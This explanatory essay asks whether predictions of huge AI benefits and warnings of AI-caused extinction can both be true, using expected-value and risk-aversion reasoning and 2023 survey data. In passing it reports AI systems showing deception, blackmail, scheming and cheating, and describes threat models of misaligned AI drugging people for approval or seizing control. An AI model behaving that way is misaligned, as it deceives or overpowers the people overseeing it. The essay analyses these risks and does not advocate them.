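# Are claims about the benefits of AI and claims about catastrophic risk in logical conflict?

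## What do the two sides claim?

Two kinds of prediction dominate public argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One is that AI will soon cure most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and speed up science many times over. The other is that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Journalists and politicians tend to cast the people who make these predictions as opponents, "boosters" against "doomers", but the predictions are more specific and more conditional than these labels suggest.

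### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI roughly as good as skilled humans at nearly all mental tasks, such as the desk work of a lawyer, a programmer or a chemist. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every such task. Not everyone who expects AGI also expects superintelligence, and the most serious warnings are about superintelligence.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well by some measure, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so it may end up aiming at something other than what they had in mind. For example, a chatbot that learns from its users' approval may learn to flatter them. Flattery from a chatbot is a nuisance, but the same gap between intended and learned goals could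 be deadly in a system able to run laboratories or power grids. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person means harm and the system does exactly what that person tells it to do.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of nearly all of humanity's prospects. This includes some futures in which people survive, such as one where machines govern the world for their own ends and people can never regain control. An optimist about AI thinks good outcomes are more likely than bad ones, and a pessimist thinks the reverse, but neither has to be certain.

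### The benefit claim

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is one of the most detailed accounts of the benefits of AI. It was written by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, though he is better known for his warnings. The essay describes what might happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a term Amodei prefers to AGI, which he finds imprecise and laden with hype. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies could run at ten to a hundred times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be well past AGI and close to superintelligence.

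Amodei's main example is biology. A tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major discovery a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and most of them are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. A few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei infers that a large supply of very able minds would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold and deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals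 take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

From this he draws up a list: prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a lifespan of about 150 years. He adds progress against poverty and gains for democracy, though he is much less sure about democracy. The tenfold figure is his informed guess as a former biologist, and he admits that he had no rigorous method for making the list. He is describing the world "if everything goes right", and his discussion of the limits on what AI could do assumes an aligned system that does not want to break laws or harm people. If the system is unaligned, he remarks, the discussion is back to risks.

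Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, attached no such condition in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He predicted an endlessly patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, faster growth in productivity and wages, and fewer deaths in war, because commanders with better advice would make fewer mistakes. He reasoned that human intelligence has produced most of what is good in civilisation, so machines that augment it will produce more.

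Andreessen dismisses the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as "a profound category error". He argues that animals have drives because evolution primed them to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He adds that those who fear extinction propose no test that could prove them wrong. He also suspects their motives, and draws a comparison with the American prohibition of alcohol, when sincere Baptists campaigned for a ban and bootleggers grew rich on it. The bootleggers of AI, he says, are company heads who hope that regulation will shut out their competitors.

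The demand for a test is fair. The toaster comparison is a weaker argument, because things may be able to acquire goals without evolving. A chess program is not alive, but it will still take a queen that its opponent leaves unguarded. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei considers the same argument about a robot vacuum cleaner. He answers that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating, though nobody set out to build those habits into them. Andreessen still emphasizes the benefits. In *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a conversation with Girishankar whose title uses the slang for a person's estimated probability of catastrophe, he argued that the largest gains are still to come and that many of the biggest obstacles are institutional, such as regulation.

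### The risk claim

The starkest version of the risk claim is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for many years, and Soares is its president. A review on the national security site Lawfare quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Because the prediction depends on those conditions, Yudkowsky and Soares are not claiming that every possible superintelligence would be lethal.

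Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, because of how developers train AI, people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents their reasoning, developers cannot put a wish to help people directly into a system, so they have to shape it from outside, for instance by having people approve or disapprove of its answers. A system that pursues human welfare and one that pursues signs of approval may behave alike during training, but differently once they have more power over their surroundings. For the second system, the surest way to make people express happiness might be to drug them. Training might instead leave a system with an odder preference, best satisfied by something remote from human flourishing. Similarly, the human taste for sweetness once steered people towards calories, but sucralose now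 satisfies it without any. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers will almost certainly fail to instil drives that stay safe outside the conditions of training.

The premise that a system can behave well in training for the wrong reasons is modest. "Almost certainly" is a much stronger claim, and many who share the worry don't go that far. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, says most AI safety advocates agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but are more divided over whether people would die out. Some prominent bloggers recommended the book to general readers even though they were much less certain of its main premise.

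A far weaker claim has far broader support. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. No leader of Meta had signed. The statement doesn't estimate the probability of extinction, propose a policy or mention benefits. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one percent could sign it as comfortably as someone who puts it at ninety, so the signatures are good evidence that these people took the danger seriously, but they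 don't show much about how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

### Both claims as hype

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think both sides have been fooled. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a mix of automation products with little in common, and that chatbots string together likely words without understanding them. Readers supply the meaning, as they do with any fluent text, and then assume the machine has a mind. Bender and Hanna therefore think that an optimist who expects a cure for cancer and a pessimist who expects extinction both wrongly assume a machine with godlike abilities is coming. They argue that both predictions also help the companies selling AI. Warnings that a product might end the world make it seem powerful, and a public absorbed in imagined futures pays less attention to what companies are doing now,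 including underpaid data work and automated decisions that harm people with little power to contest them.

The best part of this argument is that both sides assume something close to superintelligence is coming. If it isn't, Amodei's prediction of a century of medical progress in a decade and Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction are both wrong. The suspicion about motives is also widely held. The newsletter Disconnect treated Andreessen's essay as a new story to replace the cryptocurrency boom that his firm had promoted. On the other side, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning that it advertises its products as so good that they are bad.

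Events have weakened the premise that AI systems cannot do much. By October 2026, the Associated Press was reporting as fact that some systems solve problems beyond human capacity (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Whether a solution is correct does not depend on whether the system that found it understands anything. The suspicion about motives is more plausible for a company with shares to sell than for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build the product at all. Bender and Hanna's claims about present harms do not depend on either point, and an optimist or a pessimist could accept them without changing sides.

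### Four positions

A person can accept or reject each claim separately, which gives four positions. "Enormous benefits" here means benefits that advanced AI could bring, regardless of how likely they are.

| | Catastrophe is a serious risk | Catastrophe is not a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| **AI could bring enormous benefits** | Amodei; Yudkowsky and Soares; Altman and Hassabis | Andreessen |
| **It could not** | No obvious spokesman | Bender and Hanna |

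In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position fairly close to Bender and Hanna's, but they expect the technology to achieve more, at an ordinary pace.

It is hard to find a well-known person who accepts the claims about catastrophic risk but rejects those about benefits. The position is coherent. Someone might think that AI will make weapons easier to build while slow clinical trials hold medicine back, or that a world run by machines would be worthless even if the machines treated people well. Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn of catastrophe, reject this position. On a page of their book's website, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring AI about as fast as possible, until he concluded that alignment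 would not happen automatically. Both men still hope that technology will free people from ageing and disease, but they think that a rush to superintelligence would kill everyone first.

Many of the people who give warnings have followed this path from enthusiasm to alarm. Hinton and Bengio did much to create the methods behind current AI, and the 2023 signatories also include leading scientists behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo and OpenAI's GPT models. People still working on the technology have also raised concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow the automation of AI development. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs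 IPO push*. He was concerned about future systems that help build their successors, and rated the risk from current models as low.

Amodei has written out both halves at length. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition of powerful AI from the earlier essay word for word, so that the cures and the dangers belong to the same machine. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared overnight, and gives five answers:

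- the country might have hostile goals of its own;
- terrorists might use its people to cause destruction;
- a dictator or a company might use it to seize power;
- it might wreck the labour market or concentrate wealth merely by competing;
- the speed of change might be destabilising in ways that nobody foresees.

Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about misalignment, the problem of AI systems having hostile goals. He finds the argument that training must produce power-hungry machines too theoretical, and observes that real systems pick up a wide range of humanlike motives rather than one narrow goal. His own worry is that AI systems develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of those behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that a very capable system could act on them. A model might absorb the plots of novels in which machines rebel, or decide that it is playing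 a video game whose object is to defeat everyone else. Amodei calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", but denies that theory alone shows it to be inevitable or even probable. He writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and that a hugely better world lies beyond the danger.

His company has since made both claims to investors. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before first selling shares to the public. In their letter, the founders say the company was created in large part "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", as Ortutay reports. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. They include the ordinary risk of losing key staff and the possibility that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic's S-1 risk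 factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another warning from the filing, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Companies must disclose risks in such a filing, and their lawyers have every reason to list them all, so the warning is weaker evidence of belief than Amodei's essays are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read the document closely, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. His complaint fits poorly with the charge of doom marketing, although a company may well speak differently to investors than to the press.

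Many people, including some of the best-informed, believe both that advanced AI could bring enormous benefits and that it carries a serious risk of catastrophe. This doesn't prove the two claims are consistent, since clever people can hold contradictory beliefs, and people with money or a life's work at stake have reasons to favor both claims. The remaining questions are whether both claims can be true and, if so, what the optimists and pessimists disagree about.

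## Can high expected benefits and a serious risk of catastrophe both be true?

Most claims that AI will bring great benefits are logically compatible with most claims that it could cause a catastrophe. A surgeon can tell a patient, without contradiction, that an operation will probably restore her sight and that it has a one in ten chance of killing her. Some claims about AI do contradict each other, however, depending on how much each speaker asserts.

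Two claims are consistent if both can be true at the same time. People make claims about AI at four different strengths, often without saying which they mean.

| Strength of claim | Optimist's version | Pessimist's version |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AI could cure most diseases | AI could kill everyone |
| Probability | There is a 60 percent chance that AI cures most diseases | There is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone |
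| Net expected value | The good and bad prospects together come out positive | Together they come out negative |
| Verdict | We should go ahead | We should not |

In the top two rows, only unusually strong claims conflict. In the bottom two, the optimist and the pessimist contradict each other if they are discussing the same decision and measuring value the same way. Many disputes start when people move between rows without noticing, as when one person mentions a 10 percent risk and another hears a demand to stop.

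### Possible outcomes

Claims about what is possible rarely conflict, because each is true if it holds in at least one possible future. AI might end most disease in one future and end humanity in another. Benefits and catastrophe could also occur in the same future. A system might cure cancer in the 2030s and kill everyone in the 2050s, or it might keep people healthy for centuries while permanently removing their control over every important decision.

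Even the most dramatic predictions are compatible because they come with conditions. Current techniques might lead to human extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict, while better ones might lead to the world Amodei hopes for. Without those conditions, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and "if anyone builds it, everyone flourishes" can both be true only if nobody builds it.

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error." Taken literally, this means that such a decision is impossible, which conflicts with any claim that it is possible, even one that puts the chance at one in a million.

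### Probabilities that fit together

If two outcomes exclude each other, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "incoherent" if they leave a person open to a guaranteed betting loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how breaking the rules of probability can lead to such a loss.

Suppose a man gives doom a probability of 90 percent and a flourishing future 60 percent, and defines the two so that they cannot both happen. By his own estimates, 90 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if doom happens, and 60 cents is a fair price for a similar ticket on flourishing. If he buys both, he spends $1.50 and gets back at most a dollar, so he loses at least 50 cents whatever happens. Even if he refuses to bet, he is wrong to think both prices fair, because together they guarantee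 a loss. If he instead gave doom 10 percent and flourishing 60 percent, his estimates would be consistent, and 30 percent would remain for futures that are neither.

Most well-known estimates of the risk of catastrophe leave plenty of room for a good outcome. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, about 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. Each of them could consistently add that AI will probably turn out very well. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, could not, because his estimate of 99.99 percent leaves only a 0.01 percent chance of any other outcome.

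Some warnings contain no number. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His warning seems compatible with any forecast of benefits short of a guarantee.

Estimates that look opposed may also concern different events. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, as Scribner points out, and others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Other estimates are conditional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone develops AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. If a respondent gave exactly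 10 percent and thought there was an even chance of such AI this century, the two estimates together would imply a risk of only about 5 percent from it.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both claims can hold at once. Suppose people have a 70 percent chance of succeeding in controlling advanced AI. If they succeed, a great outcome follows 95 percent of the time. If they fail, catastrophe follows half the time, and otherwise the outcome is neither catastrophic nor great. Multiplying along each branch gives the following probabilities.

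| | Great outcome | Neither | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control succeeds (70%) | 66.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Control fails (30%) | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 66.5% | 18.5% | 15% |

A great outcome is more than four times as likely as a catastrophe, but the risk of catastrophe is still close to one in six. An optimist who says that AI will probably go very well and a pessimist who says that the danger is intolerably high could both cite this table.

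An optimist and a pessimist could easily sound further apart than they are. An optimist who assumes that AI will be controlled will talk about a 95 percent chance of a great outcome, while a pessimist who assumes that control will fail will talk about a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Both numbers are correct under their own assumptions. The two people disagree only if they assign different probabilities to control, and that probability matters a great deal. If it falls from 70 to 20 percent, with everything else the same, the chance of a great outcome falls to 19 percent and the chance of catastrophe rises to 40 percent. The two outcomes are equally likely when the chance of control is about 34 percent.

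The example optimistically assumes that AI under human control never causes a catastrophe. A dictator who controls a system might use it to rule the world forever. Giving such misuse a 2 percent chance in the top row raises the total risk to 16.4 percent.

The arithmetic cannot establish the real risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about a similar decomposition, calling it "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate". The multiplication is valid even if the stages influence one another, provided each later probability is conditional on the earlier stages, but the probabilities themselves have to be estimated by other means.

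### Gross benefit and net expected value

"High expected benefits" can refer to gross benefit, which is the good that AI would do before subtracting its harms. It can also refer to net expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability, with harms counted as negative.

In the example above, suppose a great outcome is worth 100 and a world that never builds advanced AI is worth 0, as are the middling outcomes, for simplicity. The expected gross benefit is then 66.5 (0.665 times 100). If a catastrophe is worth −200, it subtracts 30, and the net expected value is +36.5. If it is worth −900, it subtracts 135, and the net expected value is −68.5. Someone who thinks the whole gamble is terrible can therefore agree that its expected benefits are high in the gross sense. Someone who says they are high in the net sense has already judged that the benefits outweigh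 the risk.

How large a risk the benefits can outweigh is easiest to see with only two outcomes. Let AI bring a gain G with probability 1 − p and a loss L with probability p, both measured against not building it. The net expected value is

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is zero when G = p(G + L), so the break-even risk is

p = G/(G + L).

If the loss is as large as the gain, the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 50 percent. If the loss is nine times the gain, the limit is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times the gain, the limit is 1 percent. Two people who agree that the risk is 5 percent can therefore disagree about whether AI is a good bet, if one thinks extinction would be nine times as bad as success would be good and the other thinks it would be 99 times as bad. Neither has made a mistake about AI, and they may disagree, for example, about whether the loss should include people who would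 otherwise be born in the future.

Using the formula requires estimates of G and L, which are hard to make, though economists have tried. For example, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes a model by Charles Jones in which explosive growth outweighs the existential risk only if people value additional wealth in a particular way or expect to live much longer. Without advanced AI, people would still face wars, pandemics and old age, so p should be only the risk that AI adds, and G should include the benefit of any other disasters that AI would prevent.

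### Why the same numbers can lead to opposite verdicts

Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is the clearest real case. He continues to build advanced AI, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the same estimate to support stopping anyone from building superintelligence too soon. These conclusions might rest on different values for G and L, but they don't have to.

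A positive net expected value means only that building AI is better than never building it. Building it later, after more work on safety, might be better still. If building AI now is worth +10 and building it in five years is worth +40, even an optimist about AI should want to wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this choice of timing.

A company and the world as a whole also face different decisions. The proposal for an international agreement describes developers who worry about catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each has reasons to continue although all might be better off stopping. Suppose that rivals will build superintelligence anyway, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and that a more careful company could lower this to 14 percent by joining the race. The company could then say, without contradicting itself, that it should build superintelligence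 and that everybody should stop. But joining may not make the race safer, since a new competitor may also make everyone hurry.

People may also agree about every probability and every value and still differ in how they feel about risk. In standard decision theory, the value of a gamble is its expected utility, where utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. A 1 percent chance of a given improvement therefore always counts for one hundredth as much as having it for certain. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may weigh things differently. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) explains her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, with a choice between a stable job and a risky start-up. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and the job has 4, so the standard theory recommends the start-up. A cautious person who cares more about how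 badly things might go may still prefer the job.

Buchak's method starts with the value of the worst outcome, since a person is sure to get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting it. In the standard theory, the weight is that probability, p. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, r(p), such as r(p) = p². With that weight, the start-up is worth only about 3.10, while the stable job is still worth 4.

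The same method applies to a gamble on AI with a 90 percent chance of +100 and a 10 percent chance of −800, where not building is worth 0. The expected value is 90 − 80 = +10, so someone who is neutral about risk accepts the gamble. Someone who uses r(p) = p² starts from the worst outcome, −800. The good outcome is 900 better and has a probability of 0.9, so the improvement gets a weight of 0.9² = 0.81. The total is −800 + 0.81 × 900 = −71, which is below 0, so this person declines.

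With this weighting the break-even risk becomes 1 − √(L/(G + L)), which is well below the standard limit.

| Size of the loss | Highest acceptable risk, neutral | Highest acceptable risk, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 29% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 5.1% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 0.5% |

For large losses, the cautious person accepts about half as much risk. Raising L from 9 to 99 times the gain has a much larger effect.

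Philosophers dispute whether such caution is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives an example in its favour, in which two coffee drinkers both prefer one certain cup to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. The standard theory has trouble distinguishing them because it explains both preferences by assuming the second cup is worth less to them. Critics reply that people who follow rules like Buchak's may make plans they later refuse to carry out, or turn down free information. Even if the critics are right, the cautious person is not contradicting anyone's predictions about AI.

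Risk aversion also doesn't always favour caution about extinction. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that rules which give more weight to the worst outcomes sometimes recommend bringing human extinction forward. This can happen if the worst outcome is a long future full of suffering, which early extinction would prevent. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very risk-averse person might do better to work on making the future less dangerous. The reply seems right about what to do, but the first paper's argument does show that what risk aversion recommends depends on which outcome is considered the worst.

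The calculations so far assume that people have exact probabilities, and many doubt that they do. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Hinton called a 10 percent risk "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Suppose people can say only that the risk is between 2 and 25 percent. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 800, the net expected value is then between +82 and −125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey describes several rules for such cases. One rule judges each option by its lowest expected value, and would forbid this gamble. A more permissive rule allows any option that comes out best on at least one of the plausible estimates, and would allow either going ahead or stopping. Two people who are equally unsure, for the same reasons, can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

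### Is extinction infinitely bad?

One quick way to reject all these calculations is to treat extinction as infinitely bad. Even a minute chance of it would then outweigh any finite benefit, including cures and growth. High expected benefits and a serious risk could still both be true, but the benefits could never affect whether the risk is worth taking.

Taleb, Read and colleagues defend a view of this kind in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They were writing about genetically modified crops, but their argument covers any risk of what they call ruin, a total loss from which nobody can recover. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite, and infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite.

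They also argue that a one in ten thousand risk of ruin may look reasonable once, but people who keep taking it will eventually be ruined. After 10,000 rounds, the chance of ruin is about 63 percent. This is a good reason to worry about a civilization that accepts one such gamble after another, but the argument is weaker if the danger passes. If AI brought a 10 percent risk in the first year and the risk halved every year after that, the total would never reach 20 percent.

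The argument from infinity has a more basic fault, which Alan Hájek identified in Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth more than every earthly pleasure. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, replied that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe would then be just as good, because half of infinity is still infinity. So would going for a beer, since a beer drinker has some chance of finding God later. Every action would have the same infinite value, so there would be no point in deliberating.

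The same thing happens with infinite losses. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would leave some chance of extinction, perhaps from an engineered pandemic or a secret laboratory that ignored the ban, and so would a reckless race to superintelligence. If extinction is infinitely bad, both policies have an expected value of minus infinity, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the ban. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by treating some natural risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived billions of years of them, but pandemics made in a laboratory have no such record.

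One could repair the argument by ranking policies first by the chance that humanity survives, and using other benefits only to break ties. This rule distinguishes a ban from a race. However, it would also forbid a cure for every disease if the cure raised the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion, and few people would refuse such a cure. The rule also might not favour the pessimist. If AI could prevent enough pandemics and wars to make survival more likely overall, the rule would require people to build it, whatever it did to their comfort or freedom.

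Extinction would also probably not be an infinite loss. In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1991) distinguished between being "very cautious" about threats to human survival and being "extremely cautious", which means refusing anything that might reduce the chance of survival at all. He argued that extreme caution makes sense only if the expected welfare of humanity is infinite. If humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction r, it can expect to last 1/r years. Ng guessed that the risk was about 0.01 percent a year, which gives 10,000 years. If welfare stayed at its present level, a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction would then be as bad as losing 100 years of everybody's welfare. That is an enormous loss, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

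The total would become infinite if welfare kept growing faster than r forever. Ng thought this physically impossible. If the population grew 1 percent a year, after 20,000 years the mass of human bodies would exceed all the matter within 20,000 light-years. Rising average happiness could not sustain that growth forever either. He allowed that genetic engineering might make people capable of a trillion times more happiness, but that increase would still be finite.

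A finite loss can still be so large that the break-even risk is tiny. Then even a far-fetched story about the end of the world seems to justify action, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends that people first put bounds on both the probability and the size of the loss, and check whether other hypotheses deserve as much attention. This is sensible advice about risks of one in a billion, but Hinton and Amodei are talking about risks of 10 percent or more, which people take seriously in other parts of life without assuming an infinite loss.

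### Claims that do contradict each other

Some claims about AI cannot both be true, or nobody could coherently accept both:

- **"AI cannot have goals of its own" and "AI may pursue goals that nobody intended."** These contradict each other whatever the probabilities are.
- **"Catastrophe is almost certain" and "a good outcome is likely."** If the two outcomes exclude each other, nobody can combine Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent with even a modest hope for the same future.
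- **"The risk is negligible" and "the risk is 10 percent."** No ordinary use of "negligible" covers a one in ten chance that everyone dies. Vaguer dismissals are harder to judge. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, told people that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which conflicts with 10 percent only if he also thinks nuclear war fairly unlikely.
- **"The net expected value is positive" and "the net expected value is negative."** These conflict if both speakers use the same values and compare AI with the same alternative.
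- **"Everyone should go ahead now" and "everyone should stop now."** No one can follow both pieces of advice, even if the people giving them agree on all the facts.

Other contradictions are easy to miss because the forecasts concern different events. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast the chance of various disasters that AI might cause. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that everyone dies within a decade is compatible with the 2030 forecast, because most of the danger might come in the years just after, but it contradicts the 2050 forecast, however large the benefits of AI are. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a billion people by 2050, so the first outcome cannot be more probable than the second.

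## Do people hold both beliefs, and why are they so often treated as opposites?

In an October 2023 survey, nearly half of the AI researchers who thought advanced AI would probably turn out well also saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey, the largest of the field at the time, covered 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, 2025).

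### The 2023 survey

Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day. Grace and colleagues defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than AGI. The 2,704 people who answered then divided 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median answer | Average answer |
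|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for instance, people soon flourish far more) | 10% | 23% |
| Good on the whole | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on the whole | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for instance, humanity dies out) | 5% | 9% |

The averages add up to 100 percent because each person's answers did, but the medians don't have to. The average for the best outcome is more than twice the median because a minority of enthusiasts gave it very high odds.

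Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. An even larger share of the pessimists, 59 percent, gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome. Overall, 64 percent of respondents gave some chance to both extremes.

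The optimists were still less likely than other respondents to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Only 48 percent of them did, compared with 58 percent of the whole sample, so the share among everyone else must have been nearly 80 percent. The form of the question explains some of this gap. When answers have to add up to 100 percent, a person who raises the chance of a good outcome has to lower the chance of something else.

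The question also asked about the overall effect in the long run. A researcher who expected AI to cure cancer in the 2030s and kill everyone in the 2050s would have had to rate that future "extremely bad". The answers may therefore understate how much benefit the pessimists expected along the way.

Only about 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers who received an invitation took part. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, gives good reasons to doubt that the results were skewed much by worried people being more willing to answer. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar disaster as the whole group,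 5 percent.

The percentages themselves are less reliable. People who rarely estimate probabilities may write "5 percent" for any small chance, and the shares of 48 and 59 percent count everyone who wrote 5 or more. Question wording could also change the answers enormously. The combined forecasts gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but the corresponding date for every occupation was 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The survey is strong evidence that most researchers ruled out neither extreme, but only weak evidence of how likely either one is.

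In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put almost the same five options to several groups of experts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the two good outcomes received a combined 52 percent, the same as the total of the 2023 averages. Groups with a more theoretical interest in AI were less hopeful than the technical groups. Grace's surveys show that hope can fall without fear rising. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an extremely good outcome dropped from 20 to 10 percent, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5 percent.

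All these figures are now dated. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but its results were not yet out when she wrote about her methods in October 2025. In July 2026, employees of AI companies, including some who build the most advanced systems, issued a short statement that expresses both beliefs. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) begins with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". Two sentences later, it describes "a real risk" that AI systems will develop faster than people can learn to understand or control them. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed it.

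### How large and how good?

A person can expect AI to change the world enormously without expecting the change to be good. Most surveys don't distinguish between these expectations, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked about them separately. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers the panel submitted between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

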